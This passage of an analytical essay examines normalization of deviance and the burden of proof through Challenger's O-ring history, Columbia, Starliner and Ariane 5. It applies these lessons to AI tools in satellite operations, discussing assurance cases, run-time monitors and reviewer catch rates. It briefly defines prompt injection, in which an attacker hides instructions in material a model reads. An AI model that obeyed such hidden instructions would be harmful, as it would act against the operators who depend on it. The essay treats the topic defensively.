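| Predicted maximum, with the test cited in 1984 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 1.06 |
| Found in the nozzle joint of 51-B | 0.171 | 0.125 | 0.7 |

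Mulloy told the commission that the margin was about two and a half. Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, pointed out that the flight reviews had compared 0.090 with 0.095, and Mulloy agreed that this left only about 5%. The nozzle joint had no margin, and its secondary ring saved the flight.

Feynman also distrusted the predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches. Engineers had assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring, because that curve best fitted data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice the value on the curve, so actual erosion could easily be double the prediction, or 0.180 inches. That was far more than engineers had removed in either test. The joint could also fail with little erosion if gas rushed past a ring before the ring had seated.

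A better argument for a limit on erosion was that a jet of gas flows through a hole in the putty only until it fills the space behind it, so it has limited time to burn the ring. But this holds only if the primary ring seals. On 51-B it did not, so the gas kept flowing and removed far more rubber than the model's limit. The limit would have been convincing if engineers had known when the ring would seal, but the Rogers Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint worked.

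### Vaughan's definition

Vaughan began by suspecting misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she treated rule violations as essential to misconduct and therefore looked for them in the commission's report. After years in the archives she came to a different view, because NASA's own rules allowed the waivers that had looked like violations. Her account, published as *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996, comes down to four conditions:

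1. A result falls outside what the design predicted.
2. The people responsible examine it and judge the risk acceptable.
3. Their judgment becomes the standard for later results.
4. Nobody knowingly breaks a rule.

The O-rings clearly meet the first two. They also meet the third, which makes this a process rather than a single bad decision. Mulloy testified that reviewers asked whether new damage was "within our experience base", and each damaged flight enlarged that base. Robert Hotz, a member of the commission, suggested that when erosion exceeded the expected maximum, Mulloy had waived the constraint because some margin remained, and Mulloy agreed.

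The fourth condition is harder to establish. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the Shuttle program manager in Houston, and Marshall apparently did not. The commission described this as a communication failure, but if someone at Marshall knew of the requirement and ignored it, it was misconduct.

Some engineers objected, which is consistent with Vaughan's account because a group can have a norm that some members reject. Roger Boisjoly, a seal expert at Thiokol, warned his managers in July 1985 that a field joint could fail the same way as the nozzle joint and kill the crew. Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors. He told the commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

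### Schedule, money and misconduct

There is good evidence of schedule pressure. NASA cut the Shuttle's orbital test programme from six flights to four, then declared the vehicle "operational". The Rogers Commission noted that critics found this misleading. Two Shuttle managers told the commission that NASA had approved the 1983 waiver so that the sixth flight could go ahead, although Weeks denied it. But schedule pressure does not explain why Thiokol dismissed joint rotation in 1977, more than three years before the first launch.

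Four companies bid to build the boosters, and NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol last for design, development and verification. NASA chose Thiokol mainly because it was the cheapest. The contract was worth an estimated $800 million, and admitting to a bad joint would have been expensive. But Thiokol also had a financial reason to fix the joint. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor if the company did not find a solution in time.

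The case for misconduct is that senior officials were not told about the danger. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell their superiors. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup. The strongest evidence against deliberate concealment is the briefing that headquarters received in August 1985. The commission found it detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, yet headquarters let the Shuttle keep flying.

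A weak safety organisation made it easier to accept damaged seals. Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager, told the Rogers Commission about poor problem reporting, inadequate trend analysis, and critical discussions held without safety staff.

These explanations are compatible, but they fit different parts of the history. Vaughan's best fits the reviews of 1984 and 1985, in which people discussed the damage openly and approved the next flight. Cost and schedule better explain the slow work on a new joint. Stricter rules may stop people from hiding a problem, but they will not help much if honest people can follow them and still accept a bad argument, so prevention also requires someone to examine the argument.

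### Columbia and Starliner

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the External Tank and broken a hole in the left wing's heat protection. The Shuttle's requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the orbiter. But foam had struck orbiters since the first flight, and NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between missions. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers ordered a study but cleared the next flight.

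This history meets Vaughan's first three conditions about as well as the O-ring history does. *Assumption Management in Complex Spaceflight* (Mistry, 2026), a NASA technical paper, likewise groups Columbia with Challenger as a failure to interpret warnings. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing and managers did not pursue them. That decision fits less well because it was a failure to investigate, although the belief that foam was a maintenance problem probably contributed. Columbia is also not a fully independent test of the concept, because Vaughan worked with the investigators and helped shape their report.

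Boeing's Starliner capsule is a more doubtful case. In June 2024, its first crewed flight carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Five thrusters shut down during the approach and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its motion, according to SpaceQ's account of NASA's investigation report. NASA brought Starliner back without a crew that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. When NASA released the report in February 2026, it classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the same category as Challenger and Columbia.

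Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the investigations of those flights often stopped before finding the cause and either applied a fix or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly" (quoted in The Space Review). Accepting an unexplained anomaly and then flying people is very close to what NASA did with the O-rings.

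But Starliner is only a partial example of normalization. Two flights are not many for a new norm to form, and engineers did try to fix the thrusters. With the crew safe on the station, managers also refused to accept the risk of bringing them back in a capsule whose thrusters NASA did not fully understand. The evidence for incentives is stronger than the evidence for a change in standards. NASA wanted two companies that could fly its astronauts, and Isaacman acknowledged that the agency had let this goal influence its decisions, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *NASA Releases Starliner CFT Investigation Report* (2026).

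### AI tools

Writers on software have begun to apply Vaughan's term to AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Johann Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recommended, argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not, and drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A company that has not yet suffered a successful attack may wrongly conclude that it is secure.

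Willison described deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards, which is looser than Vaughan's meaning. A manager using Willison's version would look for skipped steps and could miss what happened at NASA, where officials completed most of the steps and signed the forms.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reviews every line that AI writes for him, even in software that other people depend on. He compares this to using a service built by another team without reading its code, but notes that an AI tool has no professional reputation to protect. He sees "an element of the normalization of deviance" in this habit, because each correct result makes him more likely to trust the tool at the wrong moment.

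The worry is reasonable, but it differs somewhat from what Vaughan described. NASA kept flying despite visible warning signs that the joint was malfunctioning, whereas Willison is checking less because the tool keeps producing correct code. A closer parallel is a team that gets used to an AI tool making errors the team cannot explain.

Suppose a team uses an AI tool to draft a satellite's daily command schedule, and a supervisor signs every schedule. Each command should have the exact time given in an approved plan. In the third week, the tool sets a heater command two seconds early, and nobody can find out why. The heater can tolerate an error of ten seconds, so the team records a "safety factor of five" and approves the schedule. A month later, an error reaches four seconds. By then the team has seen a dozen harmless cases, so it agrees to stop reporting errors of less than five seconds.

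Then the tool makes a three-second error in the command that closes the camera's shutter before the Sun comes into view. This command tolerates an error of only one second, and sunlight destroys the detector. The team has met all four of Vaughan's conditions. The team's ten-second margin came from the heater and was never valid for the camera.

Accepting the first error would have been reasonable if the team had found that the tool rounded times to the nearest multiple of four seconds. No error could then exceed two seconds, and the factor of five would have been real for the heater. The team would also have seen at once that they could not trust the tool with the shutter. If they had then seen an error of four seconds, they would have known that their explanation was wrong.

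With learned software, a team may never find the cause of an error. Feynman thought that a past escape offered no guarantee unless people completely understood the danger, and almost no language model would meet that standard. A more practical approach is to limit what an unexplained error can do. In the example, a simple, separately tested program could compare each command with the plan and reject it if its timing was off by more than the limit for that command. The team could then accept timing errors it did not understand. It would still need other checks, because this program would not catch a command sent to the wrong heater at the right time.

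A team can reasonably accept small errors from a tool if a known cause limits their size or a check blocks larger ones, as long as the team decides in advance what would make it stop using the tool. A team that takes the worst error so far as its limit is normalizing deviance, however carefully it documents each approval. Unexplained errors should also stay on the list of open problems, no matter how old they are. The O-ring problem came off Marshall's list after a request to clear old items, while engineers were still trying to fix the joint.

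## The burden of proof in the decision to launch Challenger

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence for a decision, and what happens if nobody can. Before a Shuttle launch, it normally lay with the people who wanted to fly, and a serious doubt meant a delay. Marshall's tracking system listed the seal problem as closed on 23 January 1986. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Thiokol were instead left trying to prove that the boosters would fail. They could not, and Challenger launched the next morning.

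### The teleconference

NASA called off a launch attempt on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 11 hours of temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. The Mission Management Team met at 2 p.m. on the 27th and discussed how the cold would affect the pad's water systems, but nobody mentioned the O-rings. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the next ten hours from testimony.

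In Utah, Ebeling heard the forecast and called a meeting with Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers, who agreed that the cold was far outside their experience. Ebeling then phoned Allan McDonald, who represented Thiokol at Kennedy. McDonald got a forecast of 26°F (−3°C) for launch time and asked that Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, take part. McDonald wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

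After a short call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, believed Thiokol wanted a delay, and he suggested warning Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's Shuttle projects office, thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and he did not tell Aldrich.

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, at Marshall and at Kennedy. Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the sealing of the primary ring by hardening the rubber and thickening the grease. The joint opened as pressure built up in the motor, so the rings had to seal quickly. Tests suggested that the secondary ring would stay in contact with the metal for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, but Boisjoly did not expect it to seal reliably after that. If the primary ring had not sealed by then, the secondary ring might not work as a backup.

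Boisjoly's main evidence was the gas leak on flight 51-C, whose O-rings had been at a calculated 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any flight. The gas had blackened the grease behind two primary rings. But someone pointed out that gas had also got past rings on flight 61-A, at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the damage on 51-C was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and that he had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back.

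Thiokol did have one relevant experiment, from early 1985, in which the engineer Arnie Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. According to Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger*, the ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But the experiment left out the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place in a real motor. Mulloy, the booster manager, cited two tests at 30°F in which a ring under pressure had sealed. Those tests used a full-size ring and groove but not an actual joint, so they did not settle the question either.

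Lund presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Kilminster, the head of Thiokol's booster programme, supported him. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was trying to create a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said that with a 53°F limit, NASA might not be able to launch until April.

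Some of this criticism was reasonable. The 53°F limit was simply the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, and nobody had shown that the joint became dangerous just below it. Four motors had also sealed in ground tests with O-rings at 47°F to 50°F. But the forecast was for more than 20 degrees below any of these temperatures. McDonald could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified. Mulloy replied that the 40°F requirement applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool in a few hours, however cold the air was.

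Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, but they took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, but both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four managers present agreed to recommend launching.

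At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out their reasons. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy, to no effect. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

### From "is it safe?" to "can you prove it is unsafe?"

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove to Marshall that it was not ready. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He did not notice the change until several days later. Boisjoly quoted a colleague who felt that the engineers had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe".

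Other participants disagreed. Brian Russell of Thiokol compared the discussion to an ordinary flight readiness review, and Hardy said that "no one in their right mind would knowingly accept increased flight risk" to save a few hours. Robison and colleagues, who quote both men, reply that launching below the motor's certified temperature was itself an increased risk. In their view, NASA's position made sense only if NASA assumed the flight would succeed unless the engineers could show it would fail.

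Nobody announced that the burden of proof had shifted, so the best evidence is how the managers treated uncertainty. When the teleconference resumed, Thiokol's management described the temperature data as inconclusive and recommended launching. Normally, inconclusive data on a part whose failure could kill the crew would have been a reason to wait. Boisjoly also faced most of the demands for numbers, although Mulloy had no test of a complete cold joint to show that it would seal.

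Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol may have made matters worse, because the launch then depended on Thiokol changing its mind. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much effect on him.

### What the flight record showed

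The engineers had more evidence in their favour than they presented. NASA had recovered and examined the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven of those flights had damaged O-rings in the field joints. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analysed this record in a 1989 paper, and Cherry reprints its introduction in *Challenger*.

All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 above it. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 250. A plot of only the seven damaged flights is roughly U-shaped and seems to show no clear connection with temperature. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had the most damage, but one of the warmest, at 75°F, also had more than the flights in between. The connection appears when the plot includes the 16 undamaged flights, which were all at 66°F or above.

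The misleading plot may not have been part of the discussion that night. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley wrote that it played an important part. But Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, explains that two Thiokol employees later produced a table of the damaged flights to illustrate the reasoning, and that the actual charts were even less informative. Simonoff's account fits the charts better, since they gave temperatures for only two of the earlier flights.

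To estimate the risk at 31°F (−1°C), the joint temperature that engineers predicted for the launch, the statisticians used logistic regression. This method fits a curve to yes-or-no results, such as whether a ring had damage. If *p* is the probability of damage to one of the six primary O-rings in the field joints, and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted model is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

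The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. Each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by e^0.1156, or about 1.12. At 31°F, the right side is 5.085 − 3.584 = 1.501. The odds are e^1.501, or about 4.49 to 1, and *p* is 4.49 / 5.49 = 0.82, so the model predicts damage to about five of the six rings.

| Temperature | Flights | Primary rings with damage | Model's probability for each ring |
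|---|---|---|---|
| 53°F | 1 | 2 of 6 | 26% |
| 57–58°F | 2 | 2 of 12 | 17–18% |
| 63°F | 1 | 1 of 6 | 10% |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 of 36 | 5–7% |
| 70–73°F | 6 | 2 of 36 | 3–5% |
| 75°F | 2 | 2 of 12 | 3% |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 of 30 | 1–2% |
| 31°F (forecast) | none | none | 82% |

The model fits the flight at 75°F badly, predicting almost no damaged rings when there were two. Simonoff notes that gas had blown past these two rings without eroding them, unlike the damaged rings on other flights. Leaving out this flight raises the estimate at 31°F to 96%. The estimate also depends on how damage is counted. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares two versions of the data, which give 82% and 99%.

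The risk of damage was clearly high, but these figures are imprecise because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data, and the curve might have a different shape there. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) reanalyses the record using Bayesian statistics, which combine data with a starting belief. With a starting belief of about 80% at 31°F, the probability of damage to at least one ring is 87%, with a plausible range of 62% to 99%. Without that belief, it is 99%, with a range of 89% to 100%.

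Damage was not the same as disaster, however, since all seven of the damaged flights had returned safely. After the accident, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, in *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, worked through the remaining steps as an illustration:

1. At 31°F, each joint had a 95% chance of erosion in its primary ring, with a 90% confidence interval of 50% to 100%.
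2. Gas had blown past 7 of the 24 eroded primary rings in field and nozzle joints, or 29%.
3. The secondary ring had eroded in 2 of those 7 cases, or 29%.
4. Nobody knew how often an eroded secondary ring would fail, because none had yet done so.

Multiplying the first three figures gives about 8% for each joint. If an eroded secondary ring had a 50% chance of failing, the risk of failure would be 4% for each joint and just over 20% for at least one of the six. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

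The burden of proof was so important because, on these figures, Challenger was likely to survive the launch. Even with a perfect analysis, the engineers could not have proved that it would be lost, but a 13% chance of killing the crew was still far too high.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts, arguing that the engineers had the right theory but failed to show it. None of their 13 charts compared temperature with damage across all the flights. According to Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger*, he also criticised them for arranging the record by launch date and for using small drawings of rockets that obscured important numbers. Tufte plotted damage against temperature and claimed that if the engineers had presented a similar plot, "no one would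 have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the data for such a plot. They had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at earlier launches, among many other things, and received nothing. Air temperatures would not have been enough, because a ring warms and cools more slowly than the air. On 51-C, the air was at 64°F when the rings were at 53°F. Robison and colleagues accuse Tufte of mixing air and ring temperatures on one axis.

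The trend remains despite this last objection. Even with 51-C moved to 64°F, the four coldest flights are the only ones below 65°F, and all four had damage.

Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte plotted the wrong effect. He combined several kinds of damage into one score, whereas the engineers mainly feared blow-by, the escape of hot gas past a ring that had not sealed. The engineers had two examples of blow-by, and the one from the colder launch was much worse. Robison and colleagues admit that two cases make a weak statistical argument. But the engineers were arguing that NASA should not fly so far outside its experience with a joint that nobody fully understood, and they did not claim to have proved a trend.

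Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the commission's evidence supports him on what he knew and had asked for. The reply is less convincing on what Thiokol and NASA could have found out. McDonald got that day's temperatures from Kennedy by phone. Someone could probably have got the air temperatures for earlier launches the same way, but nobody seems to have thought of it that evening.

A better chart might have made a difference in the private caucus. Mason testified that the managers discussed Thiokol's inability to show a direct correlation with temperature, which a plot of all the flights would have shown. But the managers also relied on the backup ring, and a plot of damage to primary rings would not have answered that argument. Tufte was right that the engineers missed strong evidence, but too confident that it would have stopped the launch. The engineers' original charts had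 persuaded Lund and Kilminster to recommend a delay, but were inadequate once Marshall asked for more evidence.

### The opposite presumption

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found a similar presumption, although no engineers had been overruled. The programme had treated software as correct until someone showed it to be at fault. On that view, an exception in the inertial unit most likely meant broken hardware, so it made sense to shut the unit down and rely on the other one. The board had reason to believe that people held the same view in other areas of Ariane 5's software.

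The board favoured the opposite presumption, that software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it to be correct. Engineers could meet this burden with those methods, without absolute proof, but they had to apply them before the flight rather than wait for someone to find an error.

Presuming that a system is correct can do more harm when nobody objects. Boisjoly's warning at least forced Thiokol's managers to give reasons for launching. If nobody suspects a fault in a program, the people responsible for it don't have to explain why it is safe, and they may never work out the reasons.

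### Assurance cases

An assurance case, such as NASA's AI Safety Case, should state in writing the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, the conditions under which the claim holds, the evidence for it, and why that evidence is sufficient. It should also openly address evidence against the claim. Test results alone are not an assurance case, because someone has to explain why they apply to the planned use.

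Kilminster's reasons for launching show how writing out an argument can expose its gaps. Those reasons should have supported the claim that the joints would seal at the predicted temperature.

| Reason from Thiokol's managers | What it contributed to the case |
|---|---|
| The temperature data did not conclusively predict blow-by | Nothing, because it left the risk unknown |
| Colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat | Evidence against launching |
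| A primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst earlier flight and still seal | Relevant only if the cold ring seated in time |
| The secondary ring would seal if the primary did not | Contradicted NASA's rating of the joint, which had not counted on the secondary ring since 1982 |

A reviewer who expected a case for safety could have rejected this one without knowing whether the joint would fail.

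An operator introducing an AI tool can make the same mistake. Suppose an engineer worries that a command-drafting tool has never handled a satellite with a failed reaction wheel (a spinning wheel used to turn the spacecraft). A manager might point to months of good drafts and ask for an example of the tool failing in this situation. The engineer may not have one, but the manager still has no evidence that the tool can handle a failed wheel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses how to judge risks from AI, treats Boisjoly's experience as a lesson in how not to listen to a safety team.

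The operator of a tool that drafts commands would need to show that the drafts are usually good and that the review works. Suppose the tool makes an error in one command out of 100, and reviewers catch 95% of the faulty commands planted in a simulation. If real errors are equally easy to spot, reviewers will approve a faulty command once in every 2,000 commands. At 400 commands a day, that is one every five days on average. This rate may be acceptable for camera settings but not for commands that could permanently disable the satellite. For those, the operator would also need a separate program to reject dangerous commands.

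A tool that acts alone has no reviewer, so the operator would have to show that:

- **The tool works in the stated conditions:** The tests should cover the actual spacecraft, its likely faults and the situations in which it will use the tool.
- **Its mistakes are survivable:** A run-time monitor should block any action that could lose the spacecraft, and engineers should check that monitor by conventional methods.
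- **It can stop safely:** The spacecraft should detect when it has left the tested conditions and switch to a simpler mode that keeps it safe until people can help.
- **The case is still current:** A new model, a changed prompt or a new kind of task should require engineers to review the case again.

Presuming that a tool is faulty means that engineers must spend time gathering evidence and that some useful tools will arrive late or never. The harm from this presumption also depends on what happens without the tool. Challenger could have waited on the ground, and on the afternoon of 27 January Thiokol favoured a delay only until noon or later the next day. If waiting for warmer weather would have cut the risk of disaster from 13% to 2%, it would have been worthwhile unless the delay did more than about a tenth as much harm as losing the orbiter and its crew.

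Operators of a satellite on course to hit a piece of debris cannot postpone their decision the way launch managers can. If they will not be in contact with the satellite before the collision, forbidding an AI tool to act may be more dangerous than allowing it. They should therefore compare the tool with the real alternative, which might be a tired person, an older program or no action at all, and require evidence for both.

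A more serious objection is that no AI tool could ever meet the burden of proof, because engineers cannot test or trace a language model as fully as ordinary code. That would be true if the standard were proof that the tool will never make a dangerous mistake. Such a standard would be as unreasonable as asking Lund to prove absolutely that the motor would fail, and neither the Shuttle nor its human crew could have met it.

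The more authority a tool has, the more evidence its use should require. A tool that finds passages in a manual might need only an accuracy test and a link to each source, so that operators can check important answers. A tool that drafts commands needs evidence about its reviewers, and one that acts alone needs evidence about everything that limits its actions. Much of this evidence concerns ordinary software and people, so engineers can obtain it without fully understanding the model. If they can neither limit the damage from a mistake nor show that such mistakes are rare enough, they should give the tool less authority.

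This approach works only if operators keep track of the authority a tool actually has. If reviewers become too busy to read the commands a tool drafts, the tool is in effect acting alone, and the evidence that justified its original use is no longer enough. An assurance case should therefore state how much time reviewers need for each command and require the operator to reduce the tool's workload when reviewers do not have that time.

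## What a record of successes says about the chance of failure

By January 1986 the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and officials cited those flights as a reason to trust the next one. For spacecraft, software and AI tools alike, a run of successes sets an upper limit on the chance of failure, but a short run sets a very loose one.

### The estimates Feynman collected

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

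The history of solid-fuel rockets supported the engineers. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. His count included the first flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. Careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but he doubted that the technology of the time could reach 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

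NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. In a 1985 safety study, NASA argued that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA also argued that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgment, while uncrewed ones used numerical probability. It cited the past success of crewed flights but declined to calculate a probability from that record.

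Feynman made his own estimate of the risk from the Shuttle's main engines. They had run for a total of about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, which suggested that engineers were fixing the problems. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant at least one surprise in 500 engine-missions. The Shuttle had three engines, but some failures would affect only one, and it could abort on the other two. Feynman therefore saw no grounds for putting the risk per mission below 1 in 500, even before counting known problems that engineers had not yet solved.

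Other people's estimates for the engines varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers was closer to that of NASA's management than to that of Marshall's engineers, so the dispute was not simply between engineers and managers. The independent engineer's estimate was closest to the raw record. Three serious failures in the last 125,000 seconds come to about 1 in 80 per engine per mission, although not every serious failure would have destroyed a Shuttle.

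### How much a clean record can show

If the true risk is very small, Feynman noted, a string of perfect flights gives no precise figure for it, only a rough upper limit. To calculate that limit, suppose that every flight has the same probability *p* of failure and that one flight's result does not affect another's. The chance that *n* flights in a row succeed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

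*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true risk were higher than this bound, a run of *n* successes would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is therefore the highest risk that is reasonably plausible given the record, and the true risk may be far lower.

Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

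For the 24 flights before the Challenger loss, 0.05^(1/24) is 0.883, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per flight is 11.7%. The approximation 3/n gives 12.5%. NASA's record was therefore compatible with losing one Shuttle in every nine flights.

| Successes in a row | 95% upper bound on the risk each time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 24 (Shuttle flights before Challenger) | 12% |
| 87 (Shuttle flights between Challenger and Columbia) | 3.4% |
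| 299 | 1% |
| About 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk from flights alone, which would take more than 800 years at one launch a day. Supporting the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 would have taken 299 such flights, so the record of 24 successes could not confirm either estimate. It also did little to help choose between them, because 24 successes were almost certain if the risk was 1 in 100,000 and still had a 79% chance if it was 1 in 100. Anyone trying to settle the dispute had to look at other evidence, such as the history of similar rockets.

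The bound also assumes, above all, that future flights resemble past ones, but Challenger's last launch was much colder than the earlier ones. Another hundred successes in warm weather would have lowered the bound to 2.4% without showing how a joint behaved at 31°F. The risk had already changed before that launch, because the higher leak-test pressure had made joint damage more common.

Counting only successes and losses also leaves out useful information. *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger. Other close calls on those flights included a fire in the aft compartment in December 1983 and the shutdown of a main engine during a climb to orbit in July 1985. All of these flights brought their crews home, so the calculation above counts them the same as flights on which nothing went wrong. Feynman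 expected near failures like these to appear within a reasonable number of flights if the risk was fairly high.

### NASA's estimates in hindsight

NASA later estimated how dangerous those flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a risk model that drew on 30 years of flights to calculate the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at important points in the programme. This kind of model, called a probabilistic risk assessment, lists the ways an accident could happen and adds up their probabilities.

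The resulting estimates of the chance of failure were far higher than even the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives 1 in 12 for the first flight and then 1 in 10. A newspaper account quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) gave 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

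Successful flights can make people more confident in a vehicle, but it becomes safer only if somebody changes it. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the External Tank's foam and more debris began to hit the orbiter. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

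A careful analysis before Challenger would have missed much of this risk. When Benjamin and colleagues removed the lessons of the two accidents from the estimate for the first flight, it fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. They calculate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted. That assessment would have given roughly 1 in 50, which was still 2,000 times the managers' figure.

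The Shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk was constant, this record is compatible with a risk of about 0.2% to 5% per flight. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 falls inside that range. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been correct, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

At Hamlin's early estimate of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights, and it had one. The chance of one loss or none at that rate was about 27%, so the record neither contradicts the estimate nor strongly supports it. Hindsight may have raised Hamlin's early figures, since the analysts knew which parts had failed.

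### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates in software

A program can have a failure rate even though software does not wear out and a given input in a given situation normally produces the same result every time. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the randomness comes from the inputs. A spacecraft or aircraft feeds its program an unpredictable stream of them, and the program fails when one reaches a mistake in the code.

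A standard example of a strict reliability requirement is that a program have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such requirements are less extreme than they sound, because small risks add up across a fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for a critical aircraft system. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, that system would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

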